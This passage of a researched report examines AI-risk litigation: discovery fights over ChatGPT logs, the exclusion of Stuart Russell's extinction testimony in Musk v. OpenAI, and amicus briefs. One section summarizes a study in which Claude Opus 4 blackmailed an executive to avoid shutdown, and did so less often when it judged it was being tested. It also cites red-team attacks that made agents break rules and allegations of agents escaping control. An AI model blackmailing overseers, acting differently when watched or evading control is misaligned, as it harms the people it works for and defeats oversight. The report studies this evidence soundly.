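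Musk also had to answer questions about his own company, xAI. Gonzalez Rogers allowed evidence about the company because it bore on Musk's credibility and financial motives. He testified that running an AI company for profit "creates some safety risk" and agreed that xAI had the same problem, according to Bloomberg's *Musk Put on Defensive Over His Financial Commitment to OpenAI*.

Evidence from one case can help plaintiffs in another. After Brockman's journal came to light in Musk's suit, the newspapers and authors suing OpenAI in New York asked for it too. In March 2026, Wang ordered OpenAI to give them portions of it, according to Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit* (2026).

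### Twenty million conversations

The New York cases also led to a ruling on how much user data a court can make an AI company produce. The plaintiffs wanted to know how often ChatGPT reproduced their work. OpenAI had tens of billions of conversation logs and proposed a sample of 20 million with identifying details removed. It then offered to search the sample and hand over only the conversations that involved the plaintiffs' work.

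Wang ordered OpenAI to produce the whole sample. She reasoned that conversations with no copied text could still be relevant to OpenAI's defense of fair use, the rule that allows some copying without permission. Calculating how often ChatGPT copies articles also requires counting the conversations in which it doesn't.

OpenAI argued that no court would make Google hand over millions of irrelevant Gmail messages, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI's Privacy Bet in Copyright Suit Puts Chatbots on Alert*. Judge Wang thought three safeguards dealt with the privacy problem: the sample was at most 0.2 percent of the total, OpenAI would remove identifying details, and a protective order limited what the plaintiffs could do with the chat logs (Data Privacy and Security Insider, 2026). Techdirt's *Judge Orders OpenAI To Give Lawyers 20 Million Private Chats* (2025) objected that nobody had asked or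 notified the users. That seems fair, since the users had more at stake in their privacy than OpenAI did.

District Judge Sidney Stein upheld the order in January 2026. He distinguished the users from people whose calls the government had wiretapped, because the users had given their conversations to OpenAI voluntarily, according to National Law Review's *OpenAI Loses Privacy Gambit* (2026). Stein could review the order only for clear error or a mistake of law. He found that Wang had "adequately balanced" privacy against relevance, according to ABA Journal's *ChatGPT creator must turn over 20M chat logs in copyright litigation*.

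The ruling does not bind other courts, but it could be useful in safety cases. A family that says a chatbot encourages self-harm could ask for a random sample of conversations to find out how common the problem is. But conversations about suicide are more sensitive than requests for news articles, so a judge might insist on a smaller sample or stricter safeguards.

Wang later ordered OpenAI to produce another 88 million logs, from before it added a filter to block copied text. In a July 2026 motion, the News Plaintiffs (2026), who include The New York Times, accused OpenAI of deleting or compressing billions of conversations and hiding its ability to search its data. OpenAI had told the court in September 2024 that it did not "currently have tools" to search its training data efficiently. The plaintiffs say Monaco's second deposition, in April 2026, showed this was false. They want the court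 to bar OpenAI from using the 20 million logs and to instruct jurors that ChatGPT's copying was substantial and systematic.

These accusations are not court findings, but the motion gives an idea of how much discovery costs. The plaintiffs count at least 14 motions and 11 hearings over this evidence, more than most bereaved families could afford without lawyers willing to wait for payment.

### What the public doesn't see

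Key parts of Monaco's testimony are redacted in the public copy of that motion, which is common. A judge can issue a protective order for good cause, and AI companies usually have a plausible reason to ask for one, since source code and training data are valuable trade secrets. The law firm Paul, Weiss notes that a party that wants to change the order later must also show good cause.

Secrecy becomes harder to justify once a party files a document in court. Federal courts in California generally require "compelling reasons" to seal papers that bear on the merits of a case. Gonzalez Rogers denied most of the sealing requests filed with one of Musk's pretrial motions. Long passages of Sutskever's deposition became public, although his lawyer had marked it highly confidential from the start. But lawyers file only a small share of what they collect, and the rest usually stays private.

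A settlement can end a lawsuit before much becomes public. Megan Garcia sued Character.AI, a maker of chatbot companions, and Google after her 14-year-old son died by suicide. The companies agreed to settle in January 2026, before a jury could hear how they had tested and launched the product.

Complaints in these suits can make it seem that more has been revealed than has. The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who also died by suicide, alleged when they sued in 2025 that OpenAI had squeezed months of planned safety testing for GPT-4o into a single week. They could not yet demand OpenAI's records. The test schedule and the messages between the people who approved the launch could confirm or refute the allegation, but the family can get them only if the case lasts long enough.

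### The expert who couldn't look

Even a plaintiff who obtains the necessary files may be unable to show them to their chosen expert. In Andersen v. Stability AI, artists accuse several companies of using their work to train image generators without permission. The artists wanted help from Ben Zhao, a computer scientist at the University of Chicago whose research group makes tools to protect artists. Glaze subtly alters an artwork to stop AI models from copying the artist's style. Nightshade alters images so that models trained on them produce the wrong thing, such as a leather purse when someone asks for a cow.

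The companies objected to giving Zhao their source code and other highly confidential material. Under the protective order, they had to prove that the risk of harm outweighed the artists' need to show it to him. The artists replied that a grant-funded academic does not compete with the companies for customers. They added that work on both tools was essentially complete and that the material wouldn't help Zhao improve the tools.

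Magistrate Judge Lisa Cisneros of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California ruled for the companies in *Order Granting Defendants' Request Regarding Disclosure to Dr. Zhao* (2025). She held that Zhao was in "functional competition" with them because his tools made their products less reliable. She accepted that the existing tools were finished, but Zhao had not agreed to stop developing similar ones during the case. She was concerned that he couldn't unlearn what he read and that it might influence his later work, though she did not suggest that he would misuse the files on purpose.

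Because of this risk, the artists had to show that Zhao had unique knowledge. Cisneros agreed that few qualified experts were independent of the companies' direct competitors, but she found that Zhao was not the only one. The companies pointed out that his former student Emily Wenger was already serving as an expert in a similar case against Google. Cisneros declined to say whether she would let Wenger see the files in the artists' case.

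The artists appealed to District Judge William Orrick. In the *Order Denying Relief from Pretrial Order of Magistrate Judge* (2025), he upheld the ruling, while acknowledging that no earlier case had addressed this exact issue and that the ruling "expands" the idea of a competitor. He thought the danger to the companies was obvious even though they had offered no sworn evidence of it. Zhao may still testify, but not see the highly confidential material.

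The decision could cause trouble for plaintiffs in AI safety cases. Many of the people who best understand how models fail spend their time attacking those models, for example by finding prompts that defeat their safeguards. A company could argue that these researchers are also in an "adversarial posture". Under the uniqueness test, a judge can also exclude one expert because others exist, then exclude the next one for the same reason.

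The decision may not predict how other courts will rule. Other judges don't have to follow it, and a researcher who privately reports a flaw so that a company can fix it differs from one who releases a tool to disrupt the company's products. Zhao's refusal to pause his research also counted against him. An expert who agreed to stop related work until the case ended would have a better chance, but that is a lot to ask of an academic when a case may last for years.

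### Subpoenas to critics

AI companies can use discovery too, including against people and groups that aren't parties to the case. In 2025, OpenAI subpoenaed at least seven nonprofits that had criticized it, by NBC News's count, as part of its defense against Musk. One was Encode, which campaigns for AI regulation. Its general counsel, Nathan Calvin, said a sheriff's deputy came to his home with a subpoena for his private messages about SB 53, a California AI safety bill, among other things. Tyler Johnston, who runs a watchdog group called the Midas Project, said OpenAI wanted records of the group's contacts with journalists, congressional offices and former OpenAI employees.

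Kwon, by then OpenAI's chief strategy officer, defended the subpoenas as a normal part of litigation. Encode had filed an amicus brief supporting Musk's attempt to block OpenAI's restructuring. Kwon said OpenAI wanted to know who was funding its critics and whether they were working with Musk. Calvin and Johnston replied that Musk did not fund their groups and that OpenAI was trying to intimidate them. Encode refused to hand over the documents.

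OpenAI had some basis for asking about Musk. It had countersued him over what it called a campaign of harassment, so evidence that he was secretly directing nonprofits could have been relevant. Calvin's messages about a state bill are much harder to connect to that claim.

Someone who receives a subpoena for documents can object in writing, and then doesn't have to produce them unless a judge orders it. Political groups also have some protection under the First Amendment. In 1958, the Supreme Court stopped Alabama from forcing the NAACP, a civil rights group, to reveal its members' names. The Ninth Circuit applied the same principle to a political campaign's internal messages in Perry v. Schwarzenegger (2010). Under that decision, if a group shows that disclosure would probably discourage people from taking part, the side seeking the information must show that it is highly relevant and unavailable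 elsewhere. A small nonprofit with a strong objection may still have to pay a lawyer to make it.

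## May an AI safety expert testify, and about what?

An AI company's internal test results won't mean much to jurors unless somebody explains them. Most witnesses may testify only about what they saw, heard or did. An expert may also give opinions, even about events the expert had no part in. A professor's title may impress jurors more than it should, so the judge checks the basis for an expert's opinions before the jury hears them.

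In Elon Musk's suit against OpenAI, a leading AI researcher passed this check on everything except catastrophe.

### How a judge screens an expert

Federal judges follow Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence. Suppose someone sues over a chatbot's dangerous medical advice and calls a computer scientist who has tested the chatbot.

| Requirement | What the judge asks | What would help the computer scientist |
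|---|---|---|
| Qualification | Does the witness know this subject through training or experience? | Years spent testing chatbots, beyond a general computing degree |
| Relevance | Would the opinion help the jury decide a disputed fact? | Tests on medical questions, since nobody is suing over the chatbot's poetry |
| Sufficient facts | Is there enough data behind the opinion? | 2,000 recorded conversations instead of 20 |
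| Reliable method | Does this way of working tend to give right answers? | Doctors who grade the replies without knowing which model wrote them |
| Reliable application | Does the opinion follow from using the method on this case? | Tests of the version that the plaintiff used |

The side that calls the expert has to persuade the judge that the testimony more likely than not meets every requirement, but it doesn't have to prove that the opinion is correct. If two experts use reliable methods and still disagree, the jury chooses between them.

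This kind of screening goes back to Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals, a 1993 Supreme Court case in which two families blamed a morning sickness drug for their children's birth defects. More than 30 published studies had found no such effect, but the families had eight experts, who relied partly on animal tests and an unpublished reanalysis of the earlier data. The Court told judges to consider whether a theory can be tested and has been, whether other scientists have reviewed it, how often the method gives wrong answers, and whether the field accepts it. Judges weigh these factors together, so an opinion can do badly on one and still be admitted. The case went back to the Ninth Circuit, where the families lost.

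General Electric v. Joiner (1997) would probably help an AI company more than any other precedent. An electrician with lung cancer blamed PCBs, toxic chemicals in the equipment he worked on. His experts relied partly on studies of infant mice injected with massive doses. The Supreme Court held that the trial judge could exclude the experts because there was "too great an analytical gap between the data and the opinion proffered". An expert can't close such a gap just by insisting that the conclusion follows. The Court also told appellate judges to defer to trial judges on these questions, so two trial judges could treat the same AI expert differently and an appeals court could uphold both.

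In Kumho Tire v. Carmichael (1999), the Court extended the screening to experts whose knowledge comes from experience rather than science. A tire expert had examined a worn, blown-out tire by sight and touch and blamed a defect. The justices let the trial judge reject this method and said that experts must be as rigorous in court as they are in their ordinary work. This standard suits AI safety, a young field with few settled methods, but the parties may dispute what counts as rigor in that field.

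Some judges used to admit doubtful experts and let jurors decide how much weight to give them. A December 2023 amendment to Rule 702 emphasized that the judge must first find that the testimony meets every requirement, including sufficient data and reliable application of the method. In Engilis v. Monsanto (2025), the Ninth Circuit held that judges should not presume that an expert's testimony is admissible. The plaintiff blamed the weedkiller Roundup for his leukemia, but his expert had not reliably ruled out obesity as a cause.

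Even if an opinion passes Rule 702, a judge may exclude it under Rule 403 if the risk of unfair prejudice, confusion or wasted time substantially outweighs its value as evidence. Evidence is unfairly prejudicial if it tempts jurors to decide for a bad reason, such as fear, but not merely because it hurts the other side.

Under a separate rule, an expert may rely on hearsay if experts in the field reasonably would. But the expert usually can't repeat it to the jury unless its value in helping jurors evaluate the opinion substantially outweighs its prejudicial effect.

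The four nonprofits suing to stop AI development are in California's courts, where the leading precedent is Sargon Enterprises v. University of Southern California (2012). Sargon, a small dental implant company that had made about $101,000 in 1998, accused the university of botching a clinical trial. Its expert estimated lost profits of $220 million to $1.2 billion by assuming that Sargon would have grown to resemble the industry's leaders. The California Supreme Court upheld the trial judge's decision to exclude the estimate as speculation.

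Under Sargon, judges also exclude opinions based on material that an expert could not reasonably rely on, or on reasons that the material does not support. A lawyer for an AI company would surely cite Sargon against a forecast of extinction, which also predicts an enormous outcome without comparable past cases. California separately requires new scientific techniques to be generally accepted by scientists.

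### Stuart Russell's four opinions

Musk's expert on AI was Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, who coauthored the field's standard textbook. Russell had already answered questions about extinction in pretrial testimony in December 2025, PC Gamer reported. Musk's lawyers wanted him to give the jury four opinions:

- AI is a powerful and transformative technology.
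- Without more investment and progress in understanding and controlling AI, it poses substantial risks of misuse, malfunction and "systemic effects".
- Companies and governments have very strong incentives to pursue artificial general intelligence (AGI) despite the risks.
- If nobody adequately addresses the risks, they could become "potentially catastrophic".

OpenAI asked Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers to exclude all four. At a hearing on March 13, 2026, its lawyers accepted Russell's credentials but called the opinions his personal views, according to Local News Matters. When the judge said she would probably let him testify, they asked her to at least exclude testimony about existential risk. One argued that this testimony might make jurors worry about themselves and their families.

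Gonzalez Rogers found Russell qualified to discuss AI's power, its risks and the incentives behind it, because he had studied AI for nearly fifty years and published extensively on it, including on safety. She ruled on this in the same March 25 order of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California that dealt with the news articles.

OpenAI had objected that Russell offered no opinion on its own safety practices. The judge thought he could still help the jury decide whether OpenAI had broken its charitable commitments by pursuing profit. This makes sense given Musk's argument that he had funded a nonprofit because he thought AI was too dangerous to leave to companies chasing profit. The judge also saw no unfair prejudice in Russell's opinions, because Musk had started a for-profit AI company of his own. She didn't explain the connection, but presumably jurors who feared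 AI would have reason to distrust both sides.

OpenAI attacked the opinion on incentives separately, saying it rested on "nothing more than Russell's say-so" and an anonymous news article. Gonzalez Rogers disagreed, pointing to Russell's long experience, his work on AI policy and the evidence he cited of massive private investment. That was fairly generous, since someone can understand neural networks very well without knowing much about what drives boards and governments, although the investment figures do support his point.

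The judge excluded Russell's opinion on catastrophe because it cited other people's estimates of the probability that AGI would cause human extinction. OpenAI complained that Russell hadn't analyzed the estimates himself, and Musk's side confirmed at the hearing that he did not adopt them as his own. The judge wrote that an expert can't be a "conduit" for hearsay, quoting a Ninth Circuit decision in a criminal case. OpenAI could not cross-examine the people who had made the estimates, and Russell was in no position to defend figures he didn't endorse. The judge also excluded the opinion under Rule 403, to the extent that it relied on "unsupported assertions of such probabilities".

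Musk's lawyers would have had trouble either way. OpenAI's lawyer told the judge that Russell himself put the risk at 1 to 3 percent a year for ten years, which comes to about 10 to 26 percent over the decade, and that he had no scientific basis for it. Musk's lawyers said they were citing industry leaders' estimates simply to show that a risk existed. That spared Russell from having to justify a figure, but it left him repeating other people's guesses. **An expert who adopts a probability of extinction has to explain where it came from, and an expert who doesn't adopt it can't just pass it on.**

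The judge excluded the expert's whole opinion, which went further than her reasons supported. Her objections were to the numbers, and she could have struck those and kept the rest. The claim that unaddressed risks could become catastrophic doesn't depend on a percentage.

### A number she let in

In the same order, Gonzalez Rogers admitted a different estimate that was hardly more scientific. Musk's damages expert, C. Paul Wazzan, attributed 50 to 75 percent of OpenAI's value to Musk's contributions. OpenAI objected that Wazzan had used no accepted method and had picked convenient factors.

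The judge replied that the expert had explained how he reached the range from four factors: Musk's share of the early funding, the stake Musk would have received under a 2017 proposal, Musk's stake in his own company xAI, and Musk's nonfinancial help. She did not fault the expert for lacking an accepted method, because startups are hard to value and the facts were unusual.

An AI expert who wants to give a probability of catastrophe could follow the example of Wazzan, who presented his number as his own and showed the steps, so OpenAI's lawyers had something to cross-examine him about. A catastrophe expert would face two extra problems. Lawyers can compare an estimate about a startup with sale prices and investment rounds, but there is no record of past AI catastrophes to compare a probability with. Jurors may also fear a catastrophe personally, whereas they wouldn't worry about Musk's share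 of a company.

Gonzalez Rogers also said that the complaint about convenient factors affected how much weight Wazzan's testimony deserved, and was not a reason to keep it from the jury. She was quoting cases from before the 2023 amendment. After Engilis, a stricter judge might want to resolve that complaint before letting the expert testify.

The judge treated the figures Russell took from others consistently with the rest of her order. She would not let OpenAI tell the jury that the attorneys general of California and Delaware had declined to object to its restructuring, because nobody from either office would be there to answer questions. OpenAI's witnesses could say that they had consulted lawyers about Altman's firing, but not that a prominent law firm had investigated it independently.

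Musk tried to have the former executive's posts admitted despite the hearsay rule. He wanted to use them to show that he'd had no reason to discover OpenAI's commercial turn before May 2024, when the posts appeared. The attempt failed because he had previously said that he concluded in 2023 that OpenAI was becoming a for-profit venture, and that he hired lawyers that year.

### "That is not this trial"

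Musk's lawyer Steven Molo tried again on April 30, before the jury came in. NTD's *OpenAI Trial Disallows Testimony on AI Extinction Scenarios* (2026) reports that he called it "more than a little ironic" to keep scientifically accepted risks from the jurors. Gonzalez Rogers answered that Russell could discuss the risks she had found credible. When Molo insisted that extinction was a real risk, she said, "I believe you may believe that."

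The judge had also found it ironic that Musk was building AI himself despite the dangers, and she suspected that plenty of people would not want to put humanity's future in his hands. She agreed that AI carried risks. A federal court might one day hold a trial on extinction or catastrophe, she said, but "that is not this trial", and she told the lawyers that Russell could not discuss either subject.

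Russell testified on May 4 for $5,000 an hour. Ortutay and O'Brien reported that he told the jury about discrimination, lost jobs, misinformation and chatbot users whose emotional attachments spiral into psychosis. He also said that the first company to develop AGI would have "a very big advantage" and keep increasing its lead. Though barred from discussing catastrophe, he still said that the winner-take-all struggle over AI was itself a threat to humanity.

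Russell's testimony left a gap in Musk's case. eWeek's *Stuart Russell’s ‘Tension’ Warning Shows the Gap in Musk’s OpenAI Case* (2026) notes that Russell described a "tension between the pursuit of AGI and safety" but was not there to assess OpenAI's safety policies or study its corporate documents in detail. OpenAI's lawyers used cross-examination to narrow the legal relevance of his testimony. Every company pursuing AGI faces the same tension, so the tension alone can't show that OpenAI broke a promise. Musk's lawyers needed other evidence to connect it to particular decisions.

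The professor who had studied human extinction could not talk to the jury about it, but Musk, a businessman with a stake in the outcome, did. He testified that he had worried AI might cure every disease or "kill everyone", and that this was why he had wanted a charitable lab. A witness can explain his own motives without being an expert, and the jury could believe that Musk had this fear without deciding whether it was justified.

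### A verdict about dates

None of this affected the result. The jurors unanimously found that Musk had sued too late, according to WNYC's *Jury dismisses all claims in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI*. Musk called this a "calendar technicality" and said he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, according to Washington Examiner's *Musk vows to appeal after losing case against OpenAI*.

An appeal would be difficult. Musk had three years to sue, and the date when that period began is a question of fact. *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI* (Goldman, 2026) reported that Gonzalez Rogers said there was so much evidence for the jury's finding that she had been ready to dismiss the case "on the spot". The Ninth Circuit would also have little reason to review the ruling on Russell. Appeals courts generally disregard mistakes in evidence rulings if they didn't affect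 the outcome, and Russell's views on catastrophe had no bearing on when Musk found out what OpenAI was doing.

The trial did not cover Musk's antitrust claims against OpenAI and Microsoft. *Musk turns to antitrust claims over OpenAI-Microsoft alliance after charity loss* (Swift and Wilts, 2026) reports that in July 2026 he won an order that could lead to the court considering them. These claims are about competition, so they are unlikely to produce a ruling on extinction either. Swift (2026) reported that Gonzalez Rogers said the trial had shown "a lot of competition" in the AI industry, which is not a promising sign for Musk.

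The order on Russell is narrow, and other judges don't have to follow it. Gonzalez Rogers did not find that AI can't cause extinction, or that the subject is too unscientific for a courtroom. She also did not need to decide whether an expert could present a probability that the expert had actually calculated.

The balance under Rule 403 would also change in a case about catastrophe. The size of the extinction risk was at most background in Musk's suit, but the odds of disaster are central to the nonprofits' allegations, so evidence about them would matter much more. Because the nonprofits want an injunction, a judge would probably decide the facts without a jury. Judges in that position often hear disputed experts and decide afterward how far to trust them, since there are no jurors to frighten or confuse. Russell's opinion on catastrophe might therefore have a better chance of being admitted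 in such a case.

### Tests of today's models

AI safety researchers rely on several kinds of evidence, and a judge would have different objections to each.

Testimony based on controlled evaluations would probably have the best chance of being admitted, because an expert can repeat the evaluations and calculate an error rate. In *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), a study published by Anthropic, Lynch, Wright, Larson and colleagues gave 16 models access to email at fictional companies. In one scenario, the model learned from the emails that an executive who planned to shut it down was having an affair. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 resorted to blackmail in 96 of 100 runs. Assuming the runs were independent, the true rate for that scenario is probably between 90 and 98 percent.

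A company's lawyers would probably question the scenario's relevance to real use rather than dispute that arithmetic. The researchers had deliberately left the model few ways other than blackmail to avoid the shutdown, and they knew of no such blackmail by a deployed model. The lawyers could compare the experiment to the massive-dose studies in Joiner.

Both sides could use another result from the study. When the researchers prompted Claude to consider whether the situation was real, it blackmailed the executive in 55 percent of the runs in which it concluded that the situation was real, and in 6.5 percent of those in which it concluded that it was being tested. The plaintiff could argue that tests understate the danger, and the company could argue that the rate depends too much on the setup to predict behavior outside it. An expert could defend a description of what Claude did in the experiment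 much more easily than a prediction that it will blackmail customers.

Red-team findings come from people who try to make a model misbehave. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou, Lin, Jones et al., 2025) describes a public contest in which contestants made 1.8 million attempts to get 22 AI agents to break their rules, for example by revealing private data. More than 60,000 attempts succeeded.

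That is a success rate of about 3 percent, but an expert couldn't use it to tell a jury how often an agent will fail in normal use. Ordinary users aren't trying to break the agent, so they should cause failures far less often. A determined attacker can keep trying, and if each attempt had an independent 3.3 percent chance of success, at least one of 100 attempts would succeed about 97 percent of the time. If the plaintiff only has to prove that an attacker could get past the safeguards, one recorded success may be enough, provided it involved the right version of the product.

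### Incidents and trends

Incident records avoid the problem of artificial tests, at least when the incidents happened in real use, but a count of incidents alone doesn't show how common they are. In the November 2026 suit against OpenAI, California's attorney general alleges that the company has admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. That count would be alarming if OpenAI ran a thousand tests but might be reassuring if it ran a hundred million, depending on what happened. To give a rate, an expert would need to know how many tests OpenAI ran, what it counted as losing control and how many cases it missed.

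This problem is worse for records that outsiders compile from the news, because journalists write about strange or terrible failures and ignore boring ones. Those records may also be hearsay, while OpenAI's own logs would generally be usable against it. The attorney general may not need a rate, since a handful of well-documented incidents can show that OpenAI knew its agents sometimes escaped control.

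Forecasts that extend a trend depend on the starting date the expert chooses. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), Kwa, West, Becker and colleagues at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, timed skilled people on mostly software tasks. They used these times to estimate the length of task each model could complete with a 50% success rate. The best model they tested, in early 2025, managed tasks that take a person about an hour. This length had doubled about every seven months since 2019, but about every four months in the most recent data.

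Going from an hour to a month of full-time work (about 167 hours) takes about 7.4 doublings. If each doubling takes seven months, models would reach the one-month mark in mid-2029, and if each takes four months, they would reach it in late summer 2027. Both rates came from the same study, so testimony that gave the range and explained it would hold up better on cross-examination than testimony that gave only one date. An expert who gave one date would be vulnerable in much the same way as Public Citizen's statistician, who ignored the cars that didn't help his side.

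Even an accurate forecast of this kind wouldn't show that anybody will get hurt. A model that can do a month of programming could still be safe, and an expert would need other evidence to predict what it will do.

### Surveys and theory

Surveys of researchers seem to solve the problem Russell had, because they replace a few famous people's guesses with thousands of answers. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace et al., 2025) reports a 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers who had published in leading AI venues. Their median estimate of the chance that AI leads to human extinction, or to a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power, was 5 or 10 percent, depending on how the question was worded.

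An opposing lawyer would first question the survey's sampling. About 15 percent of the researchers contacted took part, and those who worry about AI may have been more willing to answer. The lawyer might then ask whether publishing on AI makes someone an expert on extinction. Field (2025) surveyed 111 AI experts for *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, and only 21 percent had heard of "instrumental convergence", one of the central arguments for the danger. It holds that AI systems with very different goals would all seek some of the same things, such as resources and survival.

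The bigger problem is that a survey measures opinions. Courts often admit consumer surveys in trademark cases because the plaintiff has to prove what consumers believe. A survey of AI researchers could help prove that a company had reason to know many of them were worried. But it is poor evidence that the true chance of extinction is 5 percent, because collecting thousands of guesses doesn't show that anyone had a reliable method for making them.

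Testimony about theoretical arguments for misalignment, meaning AI systems that pursue goals their developers didn't intend, would be the hardest to get admitted. In the best-known version, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares (2025) argue that developers can't choose precisely what goals an AI system gets from training, and that a system far smarter than people would pursue goals that leave no room for humanity. Nobody can run an experiment that would settle the argument, and it has no error rate. An opposing lawyer would ask the witness how they know each step is true.

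Some arguments of this kind may still be admissible. Under Kumho Tire, experts can testify from reasoning and experience, and Gonzalez Rogers quoted Engilis to show that the reliability test can apply to "an expert's reasoning process". Parts of the theory can also be tested. The blackmail experiment, for instance, is some evidence that a model may act against its operators to avoid a shutdown, and an expert could probably use the theory to explain why such a result matters. A judge would be much less likely to admit testimony as certain as the book's title, since that certainty is justified only if every step of the theory holds for systems that don't exist yet.

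### Should jurors hear the odds?

Molo had a point about scientifically accepted risks. In 2023, Altman himself signed a public statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. Musk's case was about why OpenAI's founders had set it up as a charity, and fear of catastrophe was one of their reasons. A jury that hears the expert discuss only bias and misinformation gets an incomplete idea of what worried the founders. In Daubert, the Supreme Court described cross-examination and opposing evidence as the traditional way to challenge shaky expert testimony, and OpenAI had ample resources for both.

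Many AI researchers accept that extinction is possible, and a survey can help prove that, but they don't agree on how likely it is, so no particular estimate is "scientifically accepted." Published estimates run from well under 1 percent to near certainty, and few come with a calculation that others can check. A juror who hears "25 percent" from a distinguished professor can't tell whether that estimate is any better than 2 percent, but it may still make her afraid for her children. For that reason, OpenAI's objection about jurors' families was a good one, though self-serving.

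Gonzalez Rogers had good reason to exclude the borrowed probabilities, but her ban on mentioning catastrophe at all is harder to justify. Russell could have told the jury that many researchers take extinction seriously and disagree widely about the odds, and that he was not offering a figure. That would have explained the founders' fears. But OpenAI would probably have wanted its own expert to answer him, and the jury might have spent a day or two on a question unrelated to when Musk should have sued.

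## What do friend-of-the-court briefs add, and does anyone check them?

Besides expert witnesses, people and groups with no part in a lawsuit can tell a court about AI risk by sending the judge a written argument, called an amicus brief or friend-of-the-court brief. The author, known as an amicus, doesn't have to be an expert. In March 2026, Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers barred expert witness Stuart Russell from discussing human extinction with the jury in Elon Musk's suit against OpenAI. Fifteen months earlier, an advocacy group had raised extinction in an amicus brief in the same case, and OpenAI had no chance to cross-examine anyone about it.

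### Who may file

In federal appeals courts, the federal government and the states can file a friend-of-the-court (amicus) brief without asking. Anyone else needs either the consent of all the parties or the court's permission. The Advisory Committee on Appellate Rules, which drafts these rules, considered abolishing the consent option but kept it, according to its *Report to the Standing Committee* (2025). An amicus normally can't file a reply or speak at oral argument, according to the Legal Information Institute's *Rule 29. Brief of an Amicus Curiae*. The Supreme Court has required neither consent nor permission since 2023.

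No nationwide rule governs amicus briefs in federal trial courts, so each judge decides whether to accept them, and judges usually do. In Anthropic's California suit against the Pentagon, Judge Rita Lin granted five requests together and let later amici file without asking permission (Lin (2026), in *Order re Amicus Curiae Briefs*).

The appellate rules pay more attention to money. An amicus must disclose whether a party's lawyers helped write the brief or a party helped pay for it. It must also name outside donors who funded the brief, but not its own members. A proposed amendment would have made groups name recent members who gave more than $100 toward a brief. The Advisory Committee on Appellate Rules (2026) dropped that part by five votes to one, after discussing complaints from the public and doubts about how big the problem was. **An amicus may have to reveal who paid for a brief, but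 nobody has to check whether the brief is true.**

Unlike a witness, an amicus doesn't take an oath or answer the other side's questions, and it doesn't have to satisfy Rule 702 as an expert witness does. The opposing party can respond in its own brief if it has the time and space, and a lawyer who knowingly lies to a court risks punishment. But nobody can make an amicus explain where a number came from. For this reason, an amicus brief is not evidence, and a plaintiff can't use one to prove what a defendant did.

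### Facts about the parties and facts about the world

Lawyers distinguish adjudicative facts, which concern the parties and their dispute, from legislative facts, which are general facts about the world that help a court decide what the law should be. Whether OpenAI's deployment safety board reviewed GPT-4 Turbo is an adjudicative fact. Whether AI models are generally reliable enough to choose military targets could be a legislative fact if a court needed to know it to make a rule for future cases.

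The rules of evidence mostly deal with adjudicative facts. Rule 201, for example, lets a judge accept an indisputable fact without proof, but only if the fact is adjudicative. Judges can look for general facts almost anywhere, including in an amicus brief.

Friend-of-the-court briefs matter most on appeal. Appellate judges don't hear witnesses, but their decisions bind lower courts in later cases, so they often want more information about the world than the trial record contains. When the Supreme Court struck down Texas abortion restrictions in 2016, the majority cited and quoted at least five such briefs, according to Solimine's *Retooling the Amicus Machine*.

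Allison Orr Larsen, a law professor at William & Mary, thinks Supreme Court justices trust friend-of-the-court (amicus) briefs too much. In *The Trouble with Amicus Facts*, Larsen (2014) described the Court as inundated with "eleventh-hour, untested, advocacy-motivated claims of factual expertise". Larsen found that about one in five of the justices' citations to amicus briefs supported a factual claim, and that the justices cited the brief rather than the source behind it. In a 2011 case about background checks on NASA contractors, for instance, Justice Samuel Alito cited a brief for the claim that more than 88 percent of American companies check their employees' backgrounds. The brief gave no source for the number.

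The number of briefs on one side can also mislead. Larsen and Devins explain in *The Amicus Machine* (2016) that specialist Supreme Court lawyers recruit suitable amici ("wrangling") and coordinate what they say ("whispering"). So thirty briefs may look like thirty independent opinions when a few lawyers planned them together.

The best reply to Larsen is that judges have to get general facts from somewhere. An amicus brief is public and signed, and the other side can answer it, whereas nobody can answer a judge's private internet search or unstated assumption. Larsen and Devins themselves thought the Court benefited from the system on balance. In the Texas case, the justices also relied heavily on the findings of a trial judge who had heard witnesses, so the briefs added to evidence that lawyers had already tested.

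That reply is less convincing for AI risk, because no trial court has yet tested the main claims. Suppose an amicus tells an appeals court that researchers put the chance of human extinction from AI at 5 percent. A judge could cite the brief for that number, and later judges could cite the opinion. No one would have had to explain how few researchers answered the survey behind the number.

### Two briefs about OpenAI

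Encode, the youth-led group that OpenAI later subpoenaed, filed the brief about extinction in December 2024. Musk had asked for a preliminary injunction to stop OpenAI from becoming a for-profit company. Judges consider the public interest before granting such an order, and Encode used that requirement to raise AI safety. Encode's *Motion for Leave to File Amicus Curiae Brief* (2024) shows that Musk consented to the filing but OpenAI and Microsoft did not.

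Encode quoted the 2023 statement on extinction that Sam Altman had signed, then said that "one need not agree that AI poses an existential risk" to want safe AI. It pointed to existing problems such as disinformation and biased algorithms.

The strongest part of the brief relied on OpenAI's own promises. OpenAI's charter commits it to stop competing with another safety-conscious project, and start helping that project, if the project comes close to building artificial general intelligence first. Encode asked how a company that owed investors a return could legally do that. It also quoted a text message in which Altman wrote that the existing structure let the board "cancel all equity if needed for safety". Gonzalez Rogers could check these points by reading the documents, without deciding how dangerous AI is.

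The polling Encode cited was much weaker evidence. In a survey by the Artificial Intelligence Policy Institute, an advocacy group, 86 percent of voters said AI could accidentally cause a catastrophe. That is evidence of what voters fear, but most voters have no special knowledge of the danger.

Gonzalez Rogers accepted Encode's brief, according to a forum post titled *Ex-OpenAI employee amici leave to file denied*. She refused the injunction in March 2025 but offered an early trial, partly because of the public interest at stake. Encode may have influenced that offer, but there is no way to tell. The brief's most visible consequence was OpenAI's subpoena.

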